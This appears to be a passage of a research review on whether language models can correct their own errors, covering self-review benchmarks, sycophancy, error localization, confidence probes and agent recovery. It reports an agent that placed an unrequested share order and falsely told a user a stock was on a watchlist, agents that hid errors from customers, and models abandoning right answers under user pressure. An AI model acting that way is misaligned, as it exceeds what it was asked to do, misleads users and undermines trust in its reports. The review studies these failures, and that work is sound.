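*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is more positive. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, covers 11 correction methods and seven sets of questions, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Self-Refine added an average of 5 points on GSM8K and 22 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but Reflexion without its external tools lost 19 points on GSM8K.

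The large gain on GPQA is doubtful because first answers averaged only 18.6%, while guessing would score 25% on the usual four-option version. The reasoning model QwQ-32B also started at only 63% on GSM8K, compared with 82% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. These low scores suggest the first prompt or the grading missed some right answers, which a second call could recover without correcting any reasoning. Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from extra review, but this rests mainly on DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model. QwQ-32B improved considerably on most of the tests, though from a low starting point.

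CorrectBench's most useful result is how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and how often it changed right answers to wrong ones. It reviewed its answers using Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions that check its draft and answers them. The table compares Claude's first-answer accuracy with the accuracy that repeated review would approach at these rates under the two-probability model.

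| Test | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | First-answer accuracy | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 31.6% | 8.1% | 32% | 80% |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88% | 89% |

So the review fixed between a third and a half of the errors, but only on GPQA did Claude have much room to improve.

In September 2026, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reported a test of 29 open-weight models, some of them trained to reason. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a text, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. The largest gain on GSM8K again came from a very low starting score, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 17% to 43%. Tie and colleagues, however, had measured 82% for the model's first answers. Among the reasoning models, a 14-billion-parameter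 version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. About half of Phi's first attempts hit a 1,024-token limit, so the test did not measure its full reasoning.

The best recent evidence for self-review comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers expected review to help most where a model can check its answer against explicit conditions. Their clearest case was SAT, in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. The table compares SAT with the open-ended questions in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The shares of errors fixed are calculated from the published counts.

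| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT errors fixed | BBEH accuracy | BBEH errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 35% → 65% | 50% | 17% → 26% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | 38% → 43% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 29% → 32% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | 35% → 47% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97% → 100% | 100% | 81% → 82% | 9% |

Stav and colleagues did not compare review with voting or with a fresh attempt, so by Kamoi and colleagues' standards they have not shown that review is the best use of the extra calls. But the SAT gains can't come only from trying again. Mistral solved about a third of the problems at first, so if its second answers had been independent attempts, it would have replaced about two thirds of its right answers with wrong ones. It replaced only 6% of them, which means it mostly identified when an assignment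 worked.

Stav and colleagues also used the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after review, but it switched away from more than three quarters of the answers it had first gotten right. This looks more like guessing again than correction. Across the subtasks of BBEH, gains were larger where two other models rated answers as easier to verify.

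### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, claims that weaker models fix a larger share of their errors and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and asked each to verify the solutions it had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, which solved 94% of the problems, fixed 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5-Turbo fixed 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 of 148 (29%). Li attributes this to strong models making "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weak ones more often make arithmetic mistakes.

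The evidence for this is limited. DeepSeek's correction rate has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35%, and three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The models also had to correct errors on different problems, because a model that is right 94% of the time fails only on the problems hardest for it. Li found a wider gap after up to three rounds, 20% for DeepSeek and 68% for GPT-3.5. However, he reports the highest rate reached in any round, and a user without the answers could not know which round to choose. The classification of errors is also uncertain, because the models classified their own errors, and Claude 3 Haiku labeled only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong.

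Stav and colleagues' results don't show a consistent relationship between a model's accuracy and the share of its errors it fixes. On SAT, the most accurate model fixed the largest share and the least accurate fixed the smallest, but on BBEH, the most accurate model fixed the smallest share. How easily a model can check its answers seems to matter more than how strong it is. Li's experiment included only wrong answers, so it can't show whether review would have improved any of the three models overall.

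### Which part was about prompts and which about models

Much of the accuracy loss reported in 2023 came from the wording of the review prompt. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama-2 to "report any serious problems", its GSM8K score fell from 62.0% to 43.5%. When they asked it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, it fell only to 58.0%. For GPT-4-Turbo, the same change of wording reduced the loss from 3.5 points to half a point, or one question out of 200. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* similarly compares five review prompts across 11 models on BoolQ. A neutral prompt did the least harm, and prompts that pushed the model to switch answers did more. Self-Refine's gains after a vague first prompt were also due to wording, since a better first prompt removed them.

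But no wording that Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain for any of the four models they tested. The models could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough for a review to help. That conclusion no longer holds for models generally. The models in Stav and colleagues' study made large gains on SAT after an ordinary request to revise, without outside information. The 2023 result still fairly describes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 on those tests, but it is a poor guide to what a current model will do with an answer it can check.

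Reasoning models do much of their checking before they give a first answer, so a separate review has fewer errors to find, and having the earlier answer in the context may make the review less accurate. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models an incorrect draft and told them to verify it before solving the problem. On hard problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% without a draft to 18% with one. But GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, though GPT-5 lost six points on another set of competition problems.

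GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate even when it had correctly judged the draft wrong. On the number puzzle Game of 24, models' new solutions resembled the wrong draft in structure more than solutions written from scratch did. The models were reviewing drafts from a few open models rather than their own, but Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly. Its accuracy declined over the rounds, while majority voting among independent answers improved steadily. So Huang and colleagues' advice to compare review with voting that uses the same amount of compute still applies to at least some reasoning models.

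### When a user objects

In ordinary use, a model often reviews its answer because a user doubts it. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested this situation in the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, answered classification questions. A simulated user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, so the challenge gave no information about whether the answer was correct. The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points on average. Researchers call this tendency to defer to the user "sycophancy".

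All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so they had some ability to distinguish weak answers, but they had more right answers than wrong ones to begin with. GPT-4 changed 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy still fell by six points. The drop also depended on the wording of the follow-up, averaging 7 points across the models for "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 23 for "I don't think so, are you sure?"

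Later work shows how much such figures depend on how the prompts are written. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, examined a benchmark in which some objections name an alternative answer and others don't. Naming an answer made three small open models follow the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question made one model give way 19 points more often and another 8 points less often.

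Training models to reason reduces sycophancy, but not reliably. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that sycophancy was up to 21.6% lower in reasoning versions of models and up to 81.4% lower in larger models. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that under repeated pressure, a reasoning model often switches to a wrong answer in its reply to the user even though its reasoning stays correct to the end.

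*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), by a different team from the 2023 study, has the most detailed current figures. Huang and Zhang tested 11 commercial models and replayed each conversation with and without the objection to subtract the changes a model would have made anyway. On moral questions, which have no agreed right answer, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Opus 5 did not change its verdict more often in either case.

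Six of the models also answered questions that required tracking two counters through a series of calculations, and the same objection had opposite effects on two of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to most kinds of objection by redoing the calculation. The share of its replies with new written working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the correct answer. When the user disagreed fairly confidently, it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly conceded without calculating anything, and abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Nine of the 11 models, including both of these, ran with extended reasoning off or at a minimum, so the results may understate how well they perform when they reason for longer.

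## Finding an error versus repairing it

When a model reviews its own answer and leaves an error in place, it may have missed the error, or it may have detected a problem but failed to fix it. Accuracy figures from review experiments don't distinguish between these cases. The distinction matters when designing a chain of model calls, because adding a good error detector helps a model that repairs errors well but rarely detects them, and won't help much if the model can't repair the errors that are flagged.

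### Locating the first wrong step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured the ability to find errors separately from the ability to correct them. They had Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn solve five kinds of puzzle one step at a time, and collected 2,186 of its solutions in a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake. For four of the puzzles, at least three people without special training went through each solution and marked the first wrong step. These annotators agreed almost perfectly, so the errors are not subtle. For the fifth puzzle, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, a program did most of the marking.

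In one solution, PaLM 2 puts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Its first three steps are correct. In the fourth, it writes that "credulity" comes before "phone" and "phone" before "ponderosa", but leaves out "hypochlorite". The fifth step puts the missing word back in its proper place, so the final answer is right, but a checker should still identify step 4 as the error.

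Five models then had to name the first wrong step in each solution or report that there was none, and only an exact match counted. GPT-4 did best, averaging 53% over the five puzzles when it judged the steps one at a time with a yes or no. It averaged 40% when it read the whole solution at once, and 43% when it reasoned about each step before judging, though the latter average includes 91% on one puzzle and 10% on another. PaLM 2 Unicorn never averaged more than 25% on its own solutions. The methods that used more calls or longer outputs also raised more false alarms, which Tyen and colleagues suspect is because each extra judgment adds another chance of one.

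Reasoning models are better at locating errors, though not on every puzzle. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output located 86% and 89% of the errors on two puzzles, but 31% to 42% on the other three. Its average of 56% is well above GPT-4's score when reading a whole solution at once, but only slightly above GPT-4's score when judging step by step.

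### Repairing an error at a known location

Tyen and colleagues used the marked locations to test repair. A program deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, and PaLM 2 rewrote that step with more randomness, trying up to eight times if it kept producing the same step. It then finished the solution as usual. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

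| Puzzle | Errors GPT-4 located, step by step | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 44% | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 65% | 44% | 20% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 68% | 37% | 22% | 11% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 43% | 18% | 11% | 0% |
| Closing brackets | 44% | 18% | 5% | 7% |

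The first column of figures also counts the solutions that GPT-4 correctly reported as free of mistakes. Right answers could become wrong even when the model was given the mistake's true location, because some solutions, like the one about the four words, contained a mistake and still ended correctly.

When PaLM 2 was given the location of the error, it repaired roughly twice as many answers, or more, on most of the puzzles. This is good evidence that difficulty finding errors was holding it back. But the paper's title suggests a sharper contrast between finding and repairing errors than the results support. PaLM 2 was poor at both, locating about a quarter of its errors and fixing an average of 28% of its wrong answers when given the true location. The researchers did not test how well GPT-4, the best model at locating errors, could repair them.

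This is also an undemanding test of repair. PaLM 2 wasn't shown the wrong step or told there had been one. It only had to solve the rest of the problem from a correct start, which takes the same ability as solving it in the first place.

In a chain of calls, the effect on right answers, shown in the last column, matters as much as the effect on wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on tracking shuffled objects, the procedure would raise the accuracy of a solver that starts at 50% to 69%, but lower the accuracy of one that starts at 99% to 93%. The formula for repeated review gives a break-even accuracy of about 87%, though this is rough because the 7% damage rate comes from only 45 solutions. In simulations with imperfect error locations, the procedure fixed a larger share of wrong answers than it spoiled of right ones once the locations were correct about 60% to 70% of the time.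 None of the five models located errors that accurately on average.

The view that locating errors is the main obstacle has persisted. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tests a way of getting models to flag a wrong intermediate result that the experimenters have already identified. It calls localization "the binding constraint" and leaves it to a separate detector.

### Confidence stated while reasoning

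A model's own confidence could serve as an error detector that takes little extra compute. Many systems for multi-step tasks ask the model how sure it is after each step and go back when its confidence drops. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether a model's confidence drops when it makes a mistake, and whether the model would correct the mistake if its confidence did drop.

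Theron used four open models that are not trained as reasoning models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters. They made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. After each step, the model had to write two percentages, one for its confidence in that step and one for its confidence that everything so far was right. He kept the problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so that no errors came from problems the model could not solve at all. Claude Opus 5.5, given the reference solution but not the percentages, marked the first wrong step in 2,017 of these attempts. In a check on 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, it found the exact step in 85, and it wrongly marked an error in only 3 of 100 correct solutions.

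The models' stated confidence barely changed when they made errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4, almost the same as on solutions without errors. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at less than 2% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also dropped this much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

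Theron summarizes this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step has lower stated confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the models scored between 0.500 and 0.561. Guessing that later steps are more likely to be wrong scored about 0.7, because Theron counted every step after a solution's first error as off track.

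The two percentages were also inconsistent. A model that assigns a 95% probability to each of five steps being right, given that the earlier ones are right, should assign about 77% to all five being right. Instead, the models wrote nearly the same number for both. They seem to have treated the second percentage as a repetition of the first.

In the second part of the experiment, Theron cut solutions off right after the first wrong step and replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%. In another version, he kept the original percentages and added a sentence such as "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error." Each model then continued eight times from each of 80 cut-off solutions, or 25 for Phi-4, which made fewer errors. He also inserted the 95% and 10% tags after correct steps. The table shows the share of continuations that ended in the right answer.

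| Model | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Wrong step, "Wait" sentence | Correct step, 95% tag | Correct step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Replacing a 95% tag with a 10% tag raised the success rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, although the tag contains no information about what went wrong. When the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the number was below 50%, the success rate after a 10% tag rose to between 32% and 39% for every model except Mistral, which stayed at 9%.

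For every model except Phi-4, the same instruction also made doubt more harmful at correct steps. Llama's success rate at correct steps fell from 76.2% with a 95% tag to 53.4% with a 10% tag. Llama went back over its work in 92% of continuations whether the step was wrong or correct, so the tag made it reconsider regardless of whether there was an error.

Theron calculates what share of a detector's alarms would have to be right for such tags to help overall. The threshold is h / (h + r), the same formula as for the error floor of a correcting call, where h is the loss at correct steps and r is the gain at wrong ones. Without the extra instruction, the threshold is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4, 56% for Llama and 67% for Mistral. These figures apply to an outside detector, such as a trained step-level verifier, because the models' own percentages carry almost no information about where the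 errors are.

Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors rather than the capacity to repair them. The claim about detection is well supported for these models, but the claim about repair is less convincing. Even after the "Wait" sentence, which identifies the wrong step, between 57% and 87% of continuations failed. According to the published counts, 42% of Mistral's ordinary attempts at the same problems and 55% to 61% of the other models' attempts gave the right answer. Each model therefore did better starting from scratch than continuing after an identified error. The comparison is rough because harder problems produce more errors, but it fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a wrong draft in the context can hurt a model even when the model has judged it wrong. Deleting a wrong step may be safer than asking a small model to correct it.

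The detection results are also limited because Theron tested no large models or reasoning models, and only tested percentages written in a fixed format in the middle of a solution. Phi-4, for example, wrote figures so close to 100% everywhere that they could hardly have shown whether a step was right. A model might register an error internally without expressing it in this format. It might also judge the same step correctly when shown it in a new session, as GPT-4 did with its false factors of 9677. Theron names both as open questions.

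### Signals inside the model

There is some evidence of such an internal signal, but it comes from factual questions rather than multi-step reasoning. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and let it answer again. The model always chose its most probable token, so a second answer could not improve on the first through random sampling.

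Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a net repair of about 15% of its errors. It rejected only 32% of its wrong answers, but few of its right ones (2%). Its stated confidence was more useful than that of Theron's models, separating right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. The difference could be due to Gemma's size or to the task, since Gemma rated its confidence once for a complete answer rather than after each step.

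The researchers trained a probe on Gemma's activations at the line break just after the answer, before any request to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe distinguished those Gemma would later reject from those it would accept with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.74 for Gemma's stated confidence. So Gemma had in effect already judged its answer before being asked to, and its stated confidence reflected only part of that judgment.

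An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that the signal affects behavior. When they replaced the answer in Gemma's input with meaningless averages, the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought back about 74% of the lost ability. But removing only those activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

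The researchers trained the probe to predict Gemma's own verdict, and Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers. The probe therefore predicts well which errors the model will catch, but this doesn't mean that the model internally detects all its errors. This is compatible with Yang and Jia's finding that models often "believe" their wrong answers.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that of the 856 wrong answers Gemma changed, about a third became right. The probe weakly predicted which changes would be correct (AUROC 0.61), while Gemma's stated confidence and the strength of its verdict did not. The researchers interpret the probe's signal as information about whether the model has the knowledge to fix the error. The signal was stronger in Qwen2.5-7B (0.77) and on a task about whether one sentence follows from another (0.86).

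Failures to detect errors and failures to repair them seem to contribute more equally here than in Theron's account. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had rejected the old one first. If it had detected every error and kept that success rate, it would have repaired twice as many as it did, but still only about a third of them.

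### Reasoning written as separate thoughts

Errors may also be hard to locate because models ordinarily write their reasoning as continuous text, in which one sentence may contain two deductions and the next only half of one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Thought-ICS, in which the model is told to write one complete thought at a time, stating only the next observation, calculation or deduction. A program numbers the thoughts. If a check finds the final answer wrong, the model must name the first faulty thought. The program then discards that thought and everything after it, and the model continues from the thought before.

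They tested it on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. In the first experiment, the system received oracle feedback identifying which answers were wrong. The main measure was how often the model went back far enough that the part it kept contained no errors. With separate thoughts this happened in about 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% when the model had to quote the faulty passage from ordinary continuous reasoning. In continuous text, the models tended to pick a passage after the original mistake. Going back far enough made a correct second attempt two to four times as likely.

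A model that always marked the first thought as the error would score 100% on this measure, because it would start over every time. Samanta and colleagues checked for this and found that the larger models mostly chose the same thought as the reference, or one close to it. The reference is uncertain, since it came from three other models whose labels all matched on only 51% of the solutions. Where the labels differed, the researchers used the earliest thought that any of the three models had marked, which makes the test harder to pass by luck.

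The method does not directly overturn the result from BIG-Bench Mistake. PaLM 2 had also written those solutions one step at a time, so separate steps alone are not enough. The tasks were also different. The models in the newer study were told that the answer was wrong and only had to locate the error, and they got credit for naming a step that was too early. On BIG-Bench Mistake, GPT-4 had to decide whether there was a mistake at all and name the exact step. Because the two studies also used different models, the best evidence that structure helps is the newer study's own comparison with continuous text.

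With oracle feedback, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percentage points over ordinary reasoning. Part of this gain came before any correction, because writing separate thoughts improved some models' first answers. As in earlier experiments with oracle feedback, some of the gain may also come from trying again. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the method produces genuine self-correction or resampling in a better format.

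When the models had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, they flagged 68% of wrong answers and also 33% of right ones. After several rounds, the system had changed 10.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Using the majority of nine verdicts gave a similar result. Acting only when all nine verdicts were negative lowered these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%, respectively.

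Most of the damage came from cases where the process ended without agreement, either because the model rejected an answer but could not find a faulty thought in it, or because it used up its rounds without accepting an answer. Changing the system to return the first answer in these cases gave a small net gain for most models. The change works because failing to find an error is evidence that there wasn't one.

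In this study, models could often locate an error if they knew there was one, but had more trouble deciding whether there was one. According to the lay summary in the ICML version of *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, localization improved with model size but self-verification did not. All eight models are considerably weaker than current frontier models, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

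### Errors that have already changed something

In all of these experiments, a program could delete a wrong step or the model could write a new answer. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a phone company's customer database, often can't undo an error that way. If it turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports success and the roaming stays on until someone turns it off.

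Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested recovery from such errors. Ten open-weight models made 4,568 attempts at tasks in three simulated environments: customer service for telecom and banking, scripted requests that require tool calls, and everyday apps. Nobody planted any errors. From the mistakes the models made, the researchers selected 129, restored each situation to the moment just after the wrong action, and had other agents take over. They gave four levels of help:

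- no help
- a notice that an earlier action was a mistake
- the notice together with the action in question
- a repair plan, which explains what the action changed and, where possible, a tested way to undo it

These levels roughly correspond to telling the agent that there is an error, then where it is, then much of how to fix it. The researchers tested twelve models, but did not run two of OpenAI's, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini, in the everyday apps. They counted a recovery as complete only if the agent had corrected the error by the end, damaged nothing else and finished the original task. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the user about the error, make no false claims and follow company policy. The table shows the share of errors corrected, followed by the share of complete recoveries.

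| Model | No help | Notice | Location | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% / 16% | 21% / 15% | 27% / 16% | 43% / 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% / 3% | 4% / 4% | 3% / 3% | 16% / 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 1% / 1% | 14% / 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 11% / 5% |

Naming the wrong action made no difference for most models, so finding the error was probably not the main obstacle. In the environment with scripted requests, the 12 models together corrected 11 errors in 444 runs without help, 11 with a notice, 11 with the location and 72 with a plan. The earlier studies tested an easier kind of repair, because a program had already removed the error. Here the agent had to work out which actions would reverse it.

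But inability to repair is only part of the explanation. In the customer service runs without a plan, every model except GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error at most 6% of the time, even when the notice had pointed it out. Most models seem to have read the notice and carried on with the task. When the repair plan told them what to do about the error, six of them mentioned it to the user in more than 60% of runs. A plan may therefore help partly by turning information into an instruction.

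In customer service, by contrast, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24% of the errors without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan, so each kind of information helped somewhat. The ability to correct errors without a plan appears to be recent. Each model made three attempts at 18 customer service errors with a known fix, for 54 runs at each level of help. GPT-5.5 corrected the error in none of the runs without help and in one with the location, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in 27 and 38 runs, respectively. With a plan, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 29 runs, so it could often carry out a repair that it could not devise or did not attempt. The comparison covers only 14 telecom tasks, and nearly all of the errors were changes to the wrong item, such as the wrong phone line.

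Agents often corrected the error but still failed the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 customer service errors but never achieved what the user wanted. In a separate test, listing the exact corrective calls in the plan raised corrections by another 14 percentage points but complete recoveries by only about 3, which is within the margin of error. Agents also sometimes undid their own corrections. In the everyday apps, by contrast, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error, such as a duplicate payment, in place.

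The low totals partly reflect which errors the researchers included. For 15 of the 129 errors, they proved that no available action could restore the correct state, and the agents corrected none of these. For another 57, they could not establish whether a fix existed, and the agents corrected four. On the customer service and scripted tasks with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan and 32% without one. Six of the 12 models completed fewer than 10% even with a plan.

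Most of the runs also continued another model's work. The ten open-weight models produced all the errors, so GPT-6.1-sol never had to recover from a mistake of its own. This design lets the researchers compare all the models on identical errors, but the results may not carry over to an agent that has its own reasons for the mistaken action in its context. Dokme and colleagues also turned reasoning off for the Qwen3 models and GPT-5.4-mini, and set it to low for GPT-6.1-sol. More reasoning might have helped the models notice a problem or plan a repair.

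### Why another study found much more recovery

A month earlier, *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) had reported that agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) on desktop tasks such as editing documents and spreadsheets. The rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half of the desktop recoveries that could be timed took no more than two steps. In a separate set of web tasks, GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of 201 errors. The study examined 1,259 recorded runs by four models. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark.

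The two studies selected very different errors. Duan and colleagues counted any error in a run, including slips with no lasting effect. In one example, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, noticed the mistake at the next step, and soon reopened the airline's site. Such an error is obvious on the screen. Dokme and colleagues included only errors that had changed stored data and still needed repair, and the system had usually reported these actions as successful.

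Duan and colleagues also defined recovery differently. They counted an agent as having recovered once it had removed the error or got past the obstacle it created, regardless of how the task ended. The agent did not have to notice the error, and 172 of the 725 recoveries across both sets of tasks showed no visible sign that it had. An agent that keeps switching between two product pages but eventually picks the right product has recovered by this definition. Agents still failed the task in 40% of the runs where they recovered from every error, and few of those failed runs would count as complete recoveries in *SecondChance*.

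The stricter study can also count a sensible response as a failure. In one of its scripted tasks, a user asked an agent to add a stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for editing watchlists, so it ordered a share and told the user the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but not erase it. The benchmark requires the order book to look as it did before the error, so it classes the error as impossible to fix, although many users would be satisfied with a cancellation.

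For the strongest model, much of the gap disappears when the conditions are more similar. If success means only correcting the error, GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in 43% of its runs without a plan on errors with a known fix. This is close to the 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the desktop, but the comparison is inexact because some of GPT-6.1-sol's runs included a notice or the error's location. None of the other 11 models exceeded 8% on the same errors. The agents in Duan and colleagues' study may also have recovered more often because they were continuing their own runs and three of the four models were strong commercial ones.

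Duan and colleagues suggest that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. After a recovery, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Agents may have learned from the first recovery, but the difference could also arise because some types of error are easier to recover from. An agent is more likely to have recovered from an error of an easy type, so later errors of the same type will tend to be easy too.

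A third study supports the idea that the kind of error matters. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) gave desktop agents either no hint, a notice that there was an error, or its location. When agents continued their own runs directly after the error, they fixed 48 errors without a hint, 33 of which were execution slips, such as a wrong click or a typing mistake. They also fixed 33 slips with either hint, so they corrected slips immediately or not at all. They tended to have trouble noticing errors of perception and locating errors of planning. Overall, the location helped these agents more than the notice did, which was not true of most models in *SecondChance*. But even with the location, they failed to recover in 58% to 69% of cases.

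## Planted errors, and training on corrections

A model that leaves an error in its own work may be unable to fix it, or may be able to but not attempt to. Researchers can seldom tell which from natural errors, because models make most of them on problems that are hard for them. Some researchers therefore plant a mistake in the text a model is working on and measure how often the model still reaches the right answer. They can choose a mistake that the model should be able to fix, and they can put the same mistake in different places.

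### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts each error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. In one version, the reply already contains "The answer is 3", which the model can continue, but it ended the reply without comment. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model starts a new reply. There, it told the user that the answer is 2.

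Tsui measures the difference with a quantity called the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct final answer on 65.2% of GSM8K problems when the user's message contained a faulty solution, and on 1.9% when its own reply contained the same solution. Its blind spot, the relative drop between the two rates, is 1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971, or about 97%.

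Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The test has three sets of problems: trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A; GSM8K problems with an error written by GPT-4.1; and harder mathematics problems with real errors made by other language models. The table shows the models' average success rates, including their rates when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

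| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Model's reply plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Stronger commercial models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Its blind spot across the three sets was 41.4%.

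These results show that the models could solve most of the problems, so lack of knowledge does not explain the failures. It is less clear whether the models detected the errors. A model that finds a faulty solution in a user's message can ignore it and solve the problem from scratch. When the faulty solution is in the model's own reply, the answer already looks finished, and the most likely continuation is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the writer's role, user or model, from the effect of the error's position in the conversation. The blind spot may therefore reflect a tendency not to reopen a finished answer as much as a failure to detect the error. Tsui offers the blind spot as an explanation of snowballing, in which models defended a wrong first answer that they could reject in a new session.

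### Errors in the middle of a solution

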